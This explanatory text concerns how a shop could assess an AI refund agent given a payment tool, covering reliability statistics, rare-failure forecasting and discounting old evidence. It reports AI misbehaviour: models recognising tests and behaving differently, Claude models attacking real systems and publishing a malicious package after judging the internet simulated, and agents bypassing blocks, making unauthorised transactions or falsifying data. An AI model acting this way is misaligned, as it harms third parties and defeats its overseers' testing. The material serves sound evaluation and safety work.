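The shop can look for hidden conditions in three steps before it relies on the old record.

Staff should first list everything the agent could do with the payment tool that it couldn't do before, on old tasks as well as new ones. They can look for risks like those posed by the misleading tools in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), which studies how agents choose among 100 tools. Some of these are nearly identical to the right tool, some are right but premature, and some are risky, such as one that deletes files. At the shop, the agent might pay a refund that it has already entered in the order system, or pay before the warehouse has received the goods.

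**2. List the safeguards that would disappear.** Staff can follow an old refund from the customer's request to the payment and note everything that could have stopped a mistake. For the 15 rejected entries, the list might look like this:

| Check in the order system | Entries it rejected | With the payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to the customer | 9 | No check unless the shop adds one |
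| The refund is no more than the price paid | 6 | No check unless the shop adds one |
| The order has no earlier refund | 0 | No check unless the shop adds one |
| The refund is under $50 | 0 | Limit raised to $5,000 |

A check that has never rejected an entry can still be useful. The agent made no duplicate refunds in 500 entries, but the 95% upper bound on its duplicate rate is 0.6%, or about one in 170. The new tool might also make duplicates more likely, because the agent would have two ways to give a refund.

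The list should include limits that nobody chose. After the Ariane 5 failure, the inquiry board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive. The shop can note the longest conversation in its log, the largest order and the longest time the agent ran without a restart, then check whether the new use would exceed any of them.

The shop may be able to keep many of the old conditions. It can make the payment tool send every request through the order system's existing checks, and give each refund a unique reference so that the payment service rejects duplicates. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board also recommended that no software function run in flight unless the flight needs it. Similarly, ordinary code could offer the payment tool only on refund tasks, so that the agent would answer order-status questions with the same tools as before. This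 depends on accurate sorting, because the agent would still have the payment tool when an order-status question was mislabelled as a refund.

**3. Retesting the old tasks.** As with a repair, engineers should run the same logged requests with and without the change in the test copy of the order system, so that they don't blame the new tool for a chance difference.

Suppose the engineers rerun all 8,000 order-status questions. Ten succeed with the old tools but fail with the payment tool added, and two do the reverse. If the payment tool made no difference, a split at least this unfavorable to it would happen only about 2% of the time. If the agent also fails on two questions in both runs, its failure rate has tripled from 0.05% to 0.15%. The engineers can then read the ten new failures to see whether a clearer description of the tool would prevent them.

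The test should use the real payment tool in a mode that moves no money, because a simplified imitation might leave out the behaviour that causes trouble, as happened when Ariane 5 was tested with a stand-in. It should also include the most demanding conditions staff expect, such as the longest conversations, a full day without a restart, and payments that succeed but return no confirmation. Customers in the logs can't respond if the agent replies differently this time, so clerks or a simulated customer will have to continue some of the conversations.

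## Raising the stakes

Even if the shop keeps every old check and the agent passes every retest, a single mistake with the payment tool could cost up to $5,000. The managers need to know how low the failure probability must be when mistakes cost that much. They also need to know whether the old probability would still hold, because larger sums can change who sends requests and how the agent handles them.

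### What a larger loss requires

If a failure in class $k$ costs $L_k$ on average, the expected loss per task is

$$\sum_k w_k\,p_k\,L_k .$$

Suppose a wrong answer costs the shop $5, a wrong address $40, a wrong small refund $50 and a wrong large refund $5,000. Suppose also that large refunds fail 1% of the time, the same as small ones. The new shares in the table are for the mix after Christmas, when large refunds make up 10% of use.

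| Task class | Failure rate | Loss per failure | Share in the log | Loss per task in the log | New share | New loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-status questions | 0.05% | $5 | 80% | $0.002 | 45% | $0.001 |
| Address changes | 0.2% | $40 | 15% | $0.012 | 18% | $0.014 |
| Refunds under $50 | 1% | $50 | 5% | $0.025 | 27% | $0.135 |
| Refunds of $50 to $5,000 | 1% (assumed) | $5,000 | none | none | 10% | $5.00 |
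| All tasks | | | | $0.04 | | $5.15 |

The overall failure rate rises less than fourfold, from 0.12% to 0.43%, but the expected loss rises about 130-fold, so a manager who watched only the failure rate would miss most of the change.

Suppose the managers decide that large refunds may add no more than $0.04 per task, which is what the agent loses now. The failure rate $p$ for large refunds must then satisfy $0.1\times p\times\$5{,}000\le\$0.04$, so it can be at most 1 in 12,500. To show this at 95% confidence, the shop would need about 37,500 large refunds without a failure, by the failure-free bound. That would take 65 years at last month's rate of 48 claims. If large refunds made up only the forecast 2% of use instead of 10%, the limit would be 1 in 2,500, and the shop would need 7,500 large refunds without a failure, or 13 years of claims.

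Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, think agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable errors stop mattering. The shop's limit corresponds to 99.992%, which is within that range. *New Paper* also reports that financial errors, such as incorrect charges, remain a common agent failure.

The $0.04 limit is a choice, though, and comparing the agent with the clerks gives a very different answer. Suppose a clerk costs $10 per large refund and gets 0.5% of them wrong. If the agent costs almost nothing to run, the shop breaks even when the agent's error rate is 0.2 percentage points higher, at 0.7%, because 0.2% of $5,000 is $10. Supporting that limit would take only about 430 clean refunds. The managers should decide which comparison to use before anyone collects data.

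The $5.15 loss figure is probably too high, because few large refunds are for the full $5,000. But the shop can't correct it by multiplying the average failure rate by the average refund if the agent fails more often on expensive claims. Suppose nine claims in ten are for $200 and fail 0.5% of the time, and the tenth is for $4,000 and fails 5.5% of the time. The average failure rate is 1% and the average claim is $580, so multiplying them gives a loss of $5.80 per claim. The true figure is $22.90, because most of the failures involve the expensive claims.

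### Losses the shop can't recover from

Averages are a reasonable guide when losses are small and frequent enough to even out. Imagine a shop could use either of two agents that each lose $0.05 per task on average. One loses $50 on one task in 1,000, and the other loses $500,000 on one task in 10 million. Over 100,000 tasks, the first costs the shop about $5,000, give or take $500, which it can plan for. The second will probably cost nothing, but there is a 1% chance that it loses $500,000 and the shop has to close.

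If the shop goes bankrupt, it can't make up for the loss with later successes. If it took that 1% chance every year for 50 years, it would have about a 40% chance of closing, even if it made a profit in every other year.

For losses of this kind, the shop should limit the chance of even one occurring over the agent's planned use. If each task has probability $q$ of ruin, the chance of at least one ruinous loss over $N$ tasks is about $Nq$ when that number is small. Keeping it below 0.1% over a million tasks requires $q$ to be below one in a billion, which is similar to aviation's target per flight hour. The shop could not collect a log long enough to support that. Its 10,000 tasks without a ruinous loss show only that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000, so the average loss could still be as high as $150 per task.

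An agent limited to $5,000 per refund can still lose $500,000 in one night by issuing a hundred wrong refunds of that size. This would practically never happen if failures were independent, but it could if someone found a message that reliably misled the agent and sent it a hundred times. Ordinary code that stops all payments after a fixed daily total would prevent such a loss without anyone having to estimate the agent's failure probability.

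### Failures that appear only at volume

A failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of appearing in the shop's log and is almost certain to appear in a million tasks. More use doesn't change its probability on any one task, but it does expose failures too rare to appear in a short record. The shop can wait to see whether a failure happens if it would cost $5, but the managers want a forecast if it would cost far more.

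Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed one from the fact that a model given the same request many times may misbehave only occasionally. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the fraction of the model's possible responses that show the unwanted behaviour. With elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ requests is

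$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The riskiest requests often contribute most of this chance, and a small test probably doesn't include the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and use a result from the statistics of extreme values. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b .$$

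They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

Suppose the shop's engineers rerun 1,000 refund claims many times each in the test copy and count payments to the wrong person. One claim in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 3.2%. Extending a line through those two points gives a forecast of 7.5% for the worst claim in 10,000 and 14% for the worst in 100,000. The shop could look for what the riskiest claims have in common before it handles that many claims.

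Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, although 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler statistical curve was off by a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. In a separate test, they varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose answers such as seeking power. The average error was 5 percentage points, but this test used multiple-choice questions and did not measure the model's actions.

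An error of this size is too large to confirm a limit of 1 in 12,500, so the method works better as a warning than as proof. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, assumed that test requests and later requests came from the same distribution, and excluded attackers who adapt to the model. They calculated most elicitation probabilities directly from the model's probabilities for particular words. That would be hard to do for an agent that takes a dozen actions, so the shop would instead have to rerun each claim hundreds of times.

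Replaying old requests has a similar limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5, but OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Attackers and the size of the prize

Higher stakes can also change who contacts the agent. Suppose a fraudulent message costs $1 of the sender's time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The average return is $0.05 for a $50 refund, so the attack loses money. For a $5,000 refund, the average return is $5 and the attack is profitable. The agent would respond to each message as before, but the shop's log contains few such messages because nobody had a reason to send them.

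Even a few attackers could push the failure rate above the shop's limit. If 2% of large claims came from attackers and a tenth of those succeeded, they would add 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, which is 25 times the limit of 1 in 12,500.

Attackers can also try again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content such as web pages and emails, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate test built from attacks submitted to a competition. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for Sol. The shop's tests should therefore measure how often an attacker succeeds given many attempts, as well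 as how often a single message succeeds.

### Whether an agent can tell a test from real use

The shop lacks evidence about large refunds, so it plans to run tests in which no money moves. Those tests are a good guide only if the agent would act the same way with real money.

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which of the two each came from. The models' AUC scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. Because the models were asked directly, the results don't show that they consider the question during a task or act on the answer.

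Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still judged that they were being tested 15% to 55% of the time. They suspected a test more often when the text resembled the writing of AI researchers. Claims invented by the shop's engineers may look artificial for the same reason.

Tests built from real requests are more convincing. When OpenAI replayed old chat conversations with newly generated replies, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests. Agents are harder to test this way because the simulated tool responses must also be convincing. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in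 the original traffic.

Evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if some of its good behaviour depended on noticing the test. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

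Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is in use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent.

If an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction $s$ of them, its measured failure rate is $1-s$ times the true one. Recognising half the tests would hide half the failures, and recognising 99% would make the measured rate a hundredth of the true one. Nobody has shown that ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a policy, disappear when an agent recognises a test. The worry applies mainly to failures an agent could avoid by being more careful, such as paying without approval.

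One check is to exclude every task in which the agent mentioned a test. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed signs of awareness. The improvement therefore didn't depend on those tasks. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones.

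Outside evaluators have become more cautious as a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But across Apollo's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. After only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model either way.

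### Real systems that agents treated as simulations

The clearest evidence about agents acting where harm is possible comes from an accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises in which its Claude models had to break into fictional companies and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models broke into real organisations' systems.

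The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in its reasoning, the model had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real.

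Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had apparently misunderstood their situation. It partly withdrew that account after a longer investigation, which also uncovered a fourth incident. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7, however, attacked much less often when the transcript included signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

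Anthropic's tests before release had found milder forms of this recklessness but did not show that it could be so severe. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

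The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe. These incidents don't provide a failure rate for an agent that handles refunds, but they do show that an agent can reason its way to treating real consequences as unreal. The shop should therefore record any live task in which its agent describes the situation as a test, even if the refund is correct.

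Clear instructions may reduce the danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated security exercises. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't yet tell how much this affected the model's actions.

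### From harmless settings to harmful ones

A long-running dispute about advanced AI concerns the same step from tests to real consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that developers can train and test a powerful system only where its mistakes are survivable, but must then rely on it where they aren't. Good behaviour in the first setting may be weak evidence of good behaviour in the second, because the system has different options there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI has a real opportunity to go rogue, that is, to act against human control. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he describes the challenge as getting safe behaviour on the first safety-critical try.

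The disagreement can be reduced to one number. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that an agent would misbehave where real harm is possible. Let $d$ be the chance that such an agent would also misbehave in a single harmless test, and assume that a safe agent never would. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the agent is unsafe is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)^n}{\pi(1-d)^n+(1-\pi)} .$$

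With $\pi$ at 10% and $d$ at 1%, 300 clean tests lower the probability to about 0.5%. If $d$ is 1 in 10,000, they lower it only to 9.7%. If $d$ is zero, it stays at 10% however many tests the agent passes. Yudkowsky in effect argues that $d$ is close to zero for the systems that matter most, either because a harmless test doesn't offer what would tempt them or because they recognise it as a test.

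One reply is that dispositions generalise, so an agent that has learned to respect limits in many settings will probably respect them in new ones. OpenAI has some evidence for this from tests it built after Astra's training ended. When a second model blocked a risky command, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra never did. When they met a warning or an access restriction, Sol looked for another way through in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%.

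This improvement was uneven. In simulated office work designed to invite mistakes, Astra took no destructive actions but made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, or 4.3% when it had instructions on when to ask for approval. Its care with data evidently didn't extend fully to money. All of these results come from harmless settings, so they show generalisation from one test to another, not from tests to situations where Astra could do real harm. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in such tests doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

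Others reply that developers can work up through intermediate cases and correct the problems they find. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes safeguards that would let developers catch and fix a misaligned model even if they can't guarantee an aligned one from the start. Carlsmith points out that an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not in every imaginable situation.

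The Claude incidents support both sides. They caused harm that people survived and learned from, and earlier tests had shown the same tendencies in a milder form. But the tests didn't predict how far those tendencies would go on real systems. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

Researchers still disagree about how reassuring experience so far is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that there is still little evidence to rule out the problem being very hard.

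Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for the shop, because it can find real cases where a mistake does limited harm. A wrong $200 refund costs the shop money but doesn't endanger it, and the agent handles the claim with the same tool it would use for $5,000. Engineers can also run the same claims in the test copy, changing only the amount, to see whether the amount alone affects the agent's decisions.

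Neither approach would reveal attackers who ignore anything below $2,000. Some losses also have no smaller version to practise on, such as the deletion of the shop's only copy of its customer records. The agent doesn't need permission to delete those records to pay refunds, so the shop should withhold that permission.

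## Counting old evidence at a discount

If the shop tests its agent on a few hundred large refunds with the payment tool, it will have a little evidence from the new role and 10,000 tasks from the old one. Assessors usually either reuse all of an old record or discard it. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts only if the system and its conditions of use were identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this could reasonably be called too strict. After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of the behaviour the assessor wants to predict. But small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so the record is still relevant, only a little less so, and it is hard to decide how much less.

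### The worst conclusion that fits a few beliefs

One option is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, updates every prior consistent with them on the data, and reports the lowest resulting confidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of failure probabilities, and few assessors can justify that much detail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, credit the conservative approach to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues.

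The simplest case has one system and one belief. Suppose an assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to know whether it meets a looser limit $b$. The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the highest value the belief allows. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $b$, because a system that barely misses the limit is the hardest kind to catch. After $n$ clean tasks, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

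$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

If the shop were 80% confident beforehand that its agent fails on at most 0.1% of large refunds, it would need 173 large refunds without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The failure-free bound requires about 300. The reduction comes entirely from the 80% belief, which the shop would struggle to defend for an agent that fails on 1% of small refunds.

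Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that such a result is conservative only for the stated beliefs, the chosen statistical model and the particular claim. If the 80% is wrong, the result can still be too optimistic.

### From one system to two

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, first applied the method to evidence from two systems, an old one and a replacement that people think is better. The assessor states how confident they are that the replacement is no worse. If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and that confidence is 90%, the worst-case average failure probability of the untested replacement is about 10%, because the worst case assigns the remaining 10% probability to a replacement that always fails.

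Testing soon removes that possibility. In an example where the assessor was 99% sure that the old system failed at most once in 1,000 demands, 1,000 failure-free tests of the replacement brought the worst-case average down to 0.104%. But no number of tests could bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor's stated beliefs left open that the replacement was exactly as good as the old system.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using beliefs about the old system as the prior for its replacement, even when the assessor is certain that the replacement is no worse. This looks cautious but can be too optimistic. In one of their examples, beliefs about the old system average one failure in 1,000 demands. After 10,000 tests of the replacement without a failure, using those beliefs as the prior gives an average of about one in 12,000, but the worst case is about one in 7,200. The replacement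 may be an improvement only if the old system was terrible, in which case it could be mediocre and still pass the tests.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied the approach to autonomous vehicles, both for a new version of a vehicle and for the same vehicle in a new environment. Salako and colleagues then worked out how different forms of the "no worse" belief change the confidence that a new system, or an existing system in a new environment, meets a given limit.

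### A vehicle that moves from winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied an invented case in which only the environment changes. A vehicle with the same software drives in the same city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. The unit of evidence is a scenario, meaning a traffic situation as it unfolds. The assessor wants to claim that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with three beliefs:

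- With 80% confidence, the vehicle fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
- With 80% confidence, the same is true in summer.
- With 90% confidence, the failure probability in summer is no higher than in winter.

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the failure probabilities in winter and summer. A prior $F$ is now a distribution over pairs of values. After $n_A$ clean winter scenarios and $n_B$ clean summer ones, the reported confidence is

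$$C=\inf_F\frac{\int_{x_B\le 0.001}(1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}\,dF}{\int(1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}\,dF}.$$

The denominator weights every pair by how well it predicts the two clean records, and the numerator includes only the pairs that meet the summer limit. The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest result across all priors that satisfy the three beliefs.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, with 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence rises from 84.4% without winter evidence to 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer scenarios, and find that further winter evidence adds less and less.

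These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula that Salako and colleagues proved for the same three beliefs gives lower ones. Write $\phi$ for the "no worse" confidence and $L(x_A,x_B)$ for $(1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}$. If $\phi$ is higher than $\theta$ and there is some winter evidence, then

$$C=\frac{(\phi+\theta-1)\,L(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)}{(\phi+\theta-1)\,L(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)+(1-\phi)\,L(0,b)+(\phi-\theta)\,L(b,b)}.$$

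The first row of the next table uses the single-system formula, and the other rows use this one. The last column shows how many clean summer scenarios would have the same effect as the winter evidence.

| Clean winter scenarios | Confidence after 200 clean summer scenarios | Equivalent summer scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% | 0 |
| 500 | 83.2% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 84.7% | 163 |
| 2,200 | 85.8% | 261 |
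| 5,000 | 83.5% | 59 |
| 10,000 | 75.5% | −489 |

Winter evidence helps most at about 2,200 scenarios, and adding more lowers the confidence. Even the ideal amount saves little summer testing, since the assessor would still need about 1,470 clean summer scenarios to reach 95% confidence, compared with about 1,730 without any winter evidence.

The decline comes from the 10% doubt. The worst prior assigns that 10% to a vehicle that never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 summer scenarios. Each winter scenario without a failure slightly raises the probability of this vehicle relative to one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons, and over many scenarios the shift becomes large. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would rarely support such a prior. The three stated beliefs don't rule it out, though, so an assessor who finds it absurd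 has to say what evidence excludes it.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, exclude it with a stronger belief. The assessor is 90% confident that the new situation is no worse, whatever the failure probability in the old one turns out to be. Old evidence then always helps, but the confidence approaches a ceiling of

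$$\frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}+(1-\phi)(1-b)^{n_B}}.$$

With 200 clean summer scenarios the ceiling is 91.5%, and with none it is exactly 90%. Unlimited winter driving would be worth only about 900 summer scenarios, because it can't reduce doubt about whether summer is worse.

### Where the "no worse" belief comes from

In the 2026 example, the 90% is based on a drop in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. The drop is a sensible reason to expect fewer failures, but no calculation produces 90% from those two percentages. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where practitioners had put a number on such a belief, although regulators rely on such beliefs. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration clears some medical devices because they are substantially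 equivalent to one already on sale.

Salako and colleagues describe several situations that could justify the belief. Engineers may have removed known defects, or added an independent safety monitor, so that the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed. The old environment may have been a deliberately stressful test, with a larger share of the hardest kinds of demand. In each case, the assessor should base the remaining doubt on how often similar changes have made things worse. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose a form of the belief because it gives the most favourable result.

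The final confidence depends heavily on the "no worse" confidence. With 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, raising the "no worse" confidence from the original 90% to 95% increases the final confidence from 84.7% to 88.5%. Any value from 20% to 80% gives 76.5%, which is lower than the 82.7% from summer evidence alone. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value, and at that level the winter record wouldn't help.

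A false belief that the new environment is no worse than the old one can do more damage than a weakly held belief. Littlewood and colleagues cite the reuse of Ariane 4's inertial unit in Ariane 5 as a case of this false belief. More successful Ariane 4 flights would have strengthened confidence in the unit without testing that belief.

The usual justifications count against the managers' proposals. Small refunds are the hardest class of case the agent has handled, so the shop already expects a higher failure rate if they make up a larger share of its work. Bypassing the order system removes a monitor. If nothing else changes, the same reasoning that supports "no worse" when engineers add a monitor supports "no better" when they remove one.

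The shop might be able to defend a weaker link, such as a belief that large refunds fail at most five times as often as small ones. But the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for small refunds is 2.1%, so even if the shop were certain of this link, it would support an upper bound of only about 10% for large ones.

The belief is much more reasonable for a narrower role. The shop could restrict the agent to refunds for parcels the warehouse had already received, which rarely failed in the earlier example, and keep everything else the same. It could then argue that refunds in the new role would fail no more often than before.

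### A fixed discount

A simpler method counts each old task as a fixed fraction of a new one. Statisticians call this a power prior, because it raises the probability of the old data to a power $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $k_0$ failures in $N_0$ old tasks and $k$ failures in $N$ new ones, each possible failure probability $p$ gets a weight proportional to

$$p^{\,k+\delta k_0}(1-p)^{\,N-k+\delta(N_0-k_0)},$$

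multiplied by whatever prior the assessor started with. Setting $\delta$ to 0 discards the old record and setting it to 1 reuses all of it. Replacing 120 summer scenarios with 1,000 winter ones amounts to a $\delta$ of 0.12.

A fixed discount that seems reasonable for a short record can be far too generous for a long one. In the vehicle example, this discount gives 84.2% for 1,000 winter scenarios, close to the conservative formula's 84.7%. For 10,000, it gives 93.4% instead of 75.5%, because it counts them as 1,200 summer scenarios and sets no limit on how much winter evidence can count. The conservative figure may be too pessimistic, but the fixed discount doesn't allow for the possibility that winter driving reveals little about summer driving.

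The power prior has one practical advantage for the shop because it can handle failures. The two-environment formulas assume records without failures in both environments, and Salako and colleagues left records with failures to later work. Suppose staff test the agent on the clerks' 250 large refunds and it fails on ten of them. The next table combines these results with the old record of five failures in 500 small refunds, starting from a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely.

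| Weight on each small refund | Refunds counted | Failures counted | Most probable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 10 | 4.0% |
| 0.12 | 310 | 10.6 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 750 | 15 | 2.0% |

Counting the old evidence at full weight would halve the estimate, but it assumes that large refunds fail as often as small ones, which the tests make doubtful. The discount limits this error but doesn't remove it. The calculation doesn't show that 0.12 is the right weight, so the managers should see the result for several weights, including zero.

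Old evidence wouldn't help much if the tests went well, either. If the agent handled all 250 large refunds correctly, adding the discounted record would raise the 95% upper limit on its failure rate from about 1.2% to 1.3%, because evidence from a class with a 1% failure rate can't help show that another class fails less often than that.

### What existing rules require

Standards bodies call an argument from past operation "proven in use". Salako and Muhammad report that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 allows such arguments for existing software components, but requires an explicit justification for each component that matters to safety. It also requires engineers to control changes and configurations. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, neither ISO 26262 nor IEC 61508 specifies how much weight to give a judgement that a change is harmless once new evidence arrives.

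*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation standard DO-178C as giving no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as defect detection rates, because the available methods didn't produce trustworthy results. Service history is a separate kind of evidence, and the shop's second proposal would fail Ferrell and Ferrell's test for service history because the proposal adds a function to those already in service.

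In their reliability profiles, Hsu and colleagues treat the model version, supporting software, tools, credentials and hosting as parts of a deployed AI agent's identity. Besides the changes already mentioned, their list of events that ordinarily void a claim includes new ways for agents to delegate work to each other. They want the profiles to distinguish changes that void a claim from those that require partial retesting and those that have no effect. They also suggest that a claim could expire after a set number of days unless it is renewed, which would help with changes that nobody notices.

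The payment tool would void the shop's claim on two grounds, since it lets the agent move funds and bypasses critical checks. But the shop can still use the old record to decide what to test, and can give it some weight in an estimate, as long as nobody presents the old claim as still valid.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Old outcomes are hardest to reuse when an agent's underlying model changes. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that after a vehicle's decision model is updated, earlier miles may no longer indicate how safe the vehicle is. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes a similar point about every software update and every expansion of the area where the cars drive. For machine-learning components, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls it probably infeasible to base confidence in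 a reliability claim on data from previous versions, because the models are so hard to explain.

A supplier that replaces a language model can't give the shop a list of the defects it removed, so the "no worse" belief has to rest mostly on how earlier replacements turned out. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, similarly use the records of earlier products to learn about the process that produced them. Each product then counts as one case, however many demands it has handled.

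By this reasoning, if the shop has been through three model updates and none made the agent worse, it has three successes rather than tens of thousands. Under the rule used earlier for development methods, $(n+1)/(n+2)$, three successes give 80% confidence that the next update will not make the agent worse. Reaching the 90% in the vehicle example would take eight successes.

Even those successes are hard to confirm. If an update raised the failure rate for refunds from 1% to 1.5%, the agent would still have about a 24% chance of failing on five or fewer of the next 500 refunds. That is a failure rate of 1% or less, so the shop could easily record a harmful update as harmless.

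The requests in the log keep more of their value than the outcomes, because engineers can rerun all 10,000 on the new model in the test copy and get direct evidence of how it performs in the old role. For this, the shop has to save the state of its database with each request, or nobody will know the right answer to a question about a parcel that arrived months ago.

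## Widening the agent's role in stages

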